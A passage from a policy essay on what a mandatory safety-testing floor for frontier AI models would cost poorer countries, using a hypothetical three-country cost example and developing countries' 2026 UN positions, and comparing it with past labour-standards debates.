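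Suppose it costs $25 million to test a frontier model and $100,000 a year to test an adapted product. Any country with companies or products to supervise also needs an office, which costs $2 million a year. The last column below shows what happens if the narrower floor leads developers to stop releasing open-weight models, so that each Belmar company has to rent a model from Arden for $60,000 a year.

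| | Floor on every AI product | Floor on the most capable models | Narrower floor, with no new open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | $102 million (1.02% of sales) | $102 million (1.02%) | $102 million (1.02%), but $12 million in new sales |
| Belmar | $22 million (11% of sales) | Nothing | $12 million (6%) |
| Corva | $4.8 million (4.8% of purchases) | $0.8 million (0.8%) | $2 million (2%) |

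Corva's figures assume that sellers pass on all their costs except those of the supervision offices, so the passed-on costs appear in both Corva's figures and the sellers'. Under the broad floor, for example, Arden's prices rise by 1 per cent and Belmar's by 10 per cent, so Corva pays $0.8 million more to Arden and $2 million more to Belmar. It also pays $2 million for its own supervision office.

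The broad floor applies the same rule to everyone, but as a share of sales it costs Belmar almost eleven times as much as Arden. Some of Corva's clinics would probably switch from Belmar's products to Arden's, because the price gap would move by about 9 percentage points. Arden's developer would gain these customers whether or not it had lobbied for the rule, and Belmar's government could reasonably call that protectionism.

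Limiting the floor to the most capable models removes nearly all of this burden and leaves Arden's unchanged. But nobody would then check whether a company in Belmar has removed the safeguards from a model it adapted.

Open-weight models are the main weakness of the narrower floor. If developers stop releasing them, Belmar loses $12 million a year to Arden's developer. Belmar might avoid this loss for a time by using models it had already downloaded, but its products would fall behind.

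The narrower floor also leaves a barrier to later entrants. If a Belmar company trained one frontier model and sold $100 million of services in its first year, the $25 million test would cost it a quarter of its sales. The same kind of testing costs Arden's developer 1 per cent of its sales.

### What poorer countries could gain

Supporters of safety rules reply that poorer countries need them too. In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue that people adopt a technology when they trust it. Their best example is M-PESA, a Kenyan service for sending money by mobile phone, which they say spread partly because customers believed it was secure.

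M-PESA is better evidence for some safety rules than for others. Its security protected customers' own money, so they had a reason to care about it. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon gives a Kenyan clinic little reason to trust the model's medical advice. The clinic would learn more from tests of the product it uses, and only the broad, more expensive floor requires those. Wiaterek co-founded an organisation that works on AI security and access. Brookings, which published the article, discloses that Google is a donor.

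Wiaterek and colleagues' argument about exposure is stronger. In 2022 a ransomware attack hit more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica, at a cost they put at about 2.4 per cent of the country's annual GDP. The attackers did not need frontier AI. But attackers using a model that made such attacks easier could do similar damage in a country that had no part in developing the model and no power to regulate its developer.

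If Corva has a GDP of $50 billion, a similar attack would cost it $1.2 billion. The narrower floor, which costs Corva $0.8 million a year, would be worth having if it reduced the yearly chance of such an attack by more than one in 1,500. The broad floor would have to reduce it by more than one in 250. Nobody knows whether either floor would achieve this, since criminals can use older models, but a country that only buys AI might reasonably want other countries to adopt the narrower one.

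Poorer countries might also get better rules by helping to write them. If they stay away, the EU and other large markets will set rules anyway, and exporters will have to follow them, as happened with privacy. Poorer countries are paying more attention to AI than before. Dunya News reports that 128 delegations raised AI at the UN this year, up from only five delegations four years ago. Some poorer countries also have minerals that AI companies need. DR Congo and South Africa both linked their minerals to AI in speeches at the General Assembly, though neither has yet shown that it can trade cobalt or platinum for influence over AI rules.

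### Where developing countries disagree

On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway launched an appeal for something like a safety floor for frontier models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed it, but nobody signed for the United States, China, India, Brazil or Nigeria.

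The developing countries that signed included Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Türkiye. The table compares some of the positions governments took at the UN that week, as reported in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026).

| Country | Position | Signed the appeal at its launch? |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Africa "must have a stake in shaping the rules" | Yes |
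| Türkiye | Governments should agree a UN convention on AI | Yes |
| Barbados | Every state should have the chance to shape the rules | No |
| DR Congo | The UN should lead, with a fund to help countries build capacity | No |
| Pakistan | Slowing frontier AI deserves serious thought but "must not become a new form of gatekeeping" | No |
| India | Each nation has a right to develop its own models and strategy | No |
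| Nigeria | "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia" | No |
| Argentina | Governments should not regulate in advance, and companies using AI agents should have limited liability | No |

African governments do not have one position. Kenya and South Africa want testing and an international institution, while Nigeria thinks the debate gives too much attention to danger. At a 2025 summit in Kigali, African governments found it easier to agree on development. Wiaterek and colleagues note that its declaration contained comparatively little about systemic risk.

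India most resembles a country that hopes to develop frontier AI later. It hosted a global AI summit in February 2026 and wants its own models, so it has more to fear from an expensive safety test than a country that only buys AI. It also stayed out of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), which China set up in Shanghai with 29 participating countries. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article, suggests that security concerns and India's other alignments may explain why it stayed out, and warns that India could lose influence.

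China presents itself as the developing world's partner. In the Security Council, it called for shared global governance of AI, while the United States rejected international controls, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). At a Shanghai conference in July, delegates warned that a divided system could isolate emerging markets and leave advanced computing in rich countries, as Chen reported in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (2026). WAICO gives China a place to act on these concerns, but it would not reassure a government that distrusts both China and the United States.

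In its 2023 Havana declaration, the G77, a UN bloc of more than 130 developing countries, rejected "technological monopolies" and unfair practices that hold back its members' development. The declaration covered technology as a whole and came before the current proposals for frontier testing. A government could cite it against a safety floor that excluded newcomers, but also against an AI company that dominated the market.

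The widest official discussion so far took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, found governments converging on four points, according to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*: AI's promise for development, the need to close gaps in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights and children, and the need for cooperation. Tests for frontier models were not among them. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, but it cannot impose rules.

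The G20, which includes the United States, China and India, has so far emphasised growth. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports that in early September its members agreed on principles for emerging technologies that aim to speed up innovation and investment. Britain wants the G20 to agree on common AI standards in 2027, so it will have to persuade some of the same governments to add obligations.

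In the 1990s, developing countries with very different labour laws could unite against the social clause because they all wanted the ILO to handle labour standards. They now agree that they want more computing power and a say in AI governance, but some prefer the UN, some have joined China's organisation and some would rather leave regulation to each country. No coalition against a safety floor exists yet, but a proposal that cut many of these countries off from useful models could quickly create one.

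### Four remedies and the labour record

Keeping the safety floor narrow would do the most to reduce its cost to poorer countries, as Belmar's bill shows. But limiting the social clause to a short list of core labour standards did not reassure its opponents, partly because the United States kept going beyond the list.

A safety floor would be even harder to keep narrow, because a threshold based on computing power has to fall as training methods improve. It could eventually reach companies like Belmar's. Supporters cannot honestly rule this out, but they could list the dangerous abilities that justify the floor and require members' consent before adding any others. They could also keep the floor separate from rules on privacy or hiring software, which the EU's critics tend to attack together with its rules for frontier models.

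Helping countries with the costs of meeting labour standards has worked better when the help was substantial, as it was for Italy in 1904 and later for Cambodia. The aid the United States could point to at Seattle was tiny compared with the cost of schooling India's child workers.

Compensation would be cheap in the three-country example. A levy of 0.2 per cent on the Arden developer's sales would raise $20 million, enough to pay for every product test in Belmar under the broad floor. The September appeal promises all regions access to scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation" but gives no sum. Free tests may also seem a poor offer to governments with bigger needs. Danish cites an estimate that closing the digital divide by 2030 would cost at least $2.6 trillion.

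Access to advanced models might be a more attractive reward, much as extra quota was for Cambodia. But a reward that one government controls can end, as Cambodia's did in 2005. In June, the US government showed that this applies to models too when it made Anthropic withdraw two. A government would therefore be unwise to accept a costly floor in return for only a promise of access. It could ask for a treaty commitment or a copy of the model to run at home, though a developer might refuse to provide a copy on security grounds.

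A real vote on the safety floor would answer the objection that Barbados, DR Congo and South Africa have all raised. The labour record is less encouraging than it looks, because the ILO gives every member a vote but cannot punish anyone. At the WTO, where penalties were available, the need for consensus blocked the social clause, and a small group still did the real bargaining at Singapore.

The Havana Charter of 1948 came closest to combining a broad vote with penalties. It never took effect, so nobody knows whether developing countries would have accepted a ruling against them. Still, it suggests that they can support a labour rule with penalties when they have helped to write it.

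An AI organisation would have to give poorer countries enough votes to influence decisions without driving out the states that host frontier developers. It could require two majorities for any change, one among all members and one among the host states. The ILO has a milder version of this compromise, since ten of the 28 government seats on its Governing Body belong to states "of chief industrial importance". The two-majority rule would stop the United States and China from imposing a change on everyone else, but would also let them block one. Votes on who is certified as meeting the standards would matter as much as votes on the standards themselves. Kenya, for example, can copy the EU's privacy law but has no vote on whether it has met the EU's standard.

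Governments have hardly tried applying labour standards equally to the strongest states. In both the campaign for the social clause and the rapid response mechanism with Mexico, other governments could see that the United States expected more of them than of itself.

The United States shows little sign of accepting a binding floor for AI. Trump has dismissed concern about AI risks as a "hoax", Dunya News reports, and American developers have made only voluntary commitments to his government. There is some demand for common rules in the United States. A letter on slowing AI development, which Fortune (2026) reported in July, called for a way to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. But neither a letter nor voluntary commitments would convince Pakistan that the rules applied to American developers.

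The strongest states matter more to an AI safety floor than they did to labour standards. A social clause could have partly worked with the United States exempt, because most of the abuses it was meant to stop were in other countries. A safety floor that exempted the United States and China would not cover most of the models it was written for, so a country like Kenya could enforce every duty in it and still face nearly the same danger from abroad.
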